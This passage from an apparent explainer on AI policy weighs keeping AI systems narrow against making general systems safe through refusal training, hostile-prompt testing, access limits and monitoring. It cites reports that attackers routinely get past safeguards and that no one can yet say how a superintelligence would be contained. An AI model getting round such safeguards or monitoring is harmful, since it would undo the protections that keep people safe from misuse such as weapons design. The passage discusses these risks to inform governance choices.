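If people kept every AI system narrow, they might miss some benefits because they might not know which narrow systems to build. A general system could notice that a problem in one field needs a method from another. Aguirre's plan would preserve more of these benefits than a ban on all general systems, since it would allow capable ones that only answer questions.

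### Making general systems safe enough

The alternative is to keep general systems and reduce their risks in other ways. Developers can train them to refuse harmful requests, test them with hostile prompts, limit what they have access to and monitor what they do. *The Singapore Consensus* is mostly about research of this kind, with only a small part on restricting a system's domain. Its approach is to use several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. Aguirre would also relax his liability rules for a general system if its developer could show it was safe and controllable.

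This approach is adequate for most office work, where people can usually catch and correct a mistake. It is much harder to justify where one failure could kill many people. The Singapore document reports that attackers still routinely get past the safeguards on general systems, and that current methods can't provide strong assurances about the most advanced ones. Suleyman writes that he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people will contain a superintelligence.

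Those are good reasons to keep a general system away from weapons and virus laboratories, but not from spreadsheet work. However, the same model can often do both kinds of work, so a company that sells it to accountants also has to stop people from using it to design a virus.
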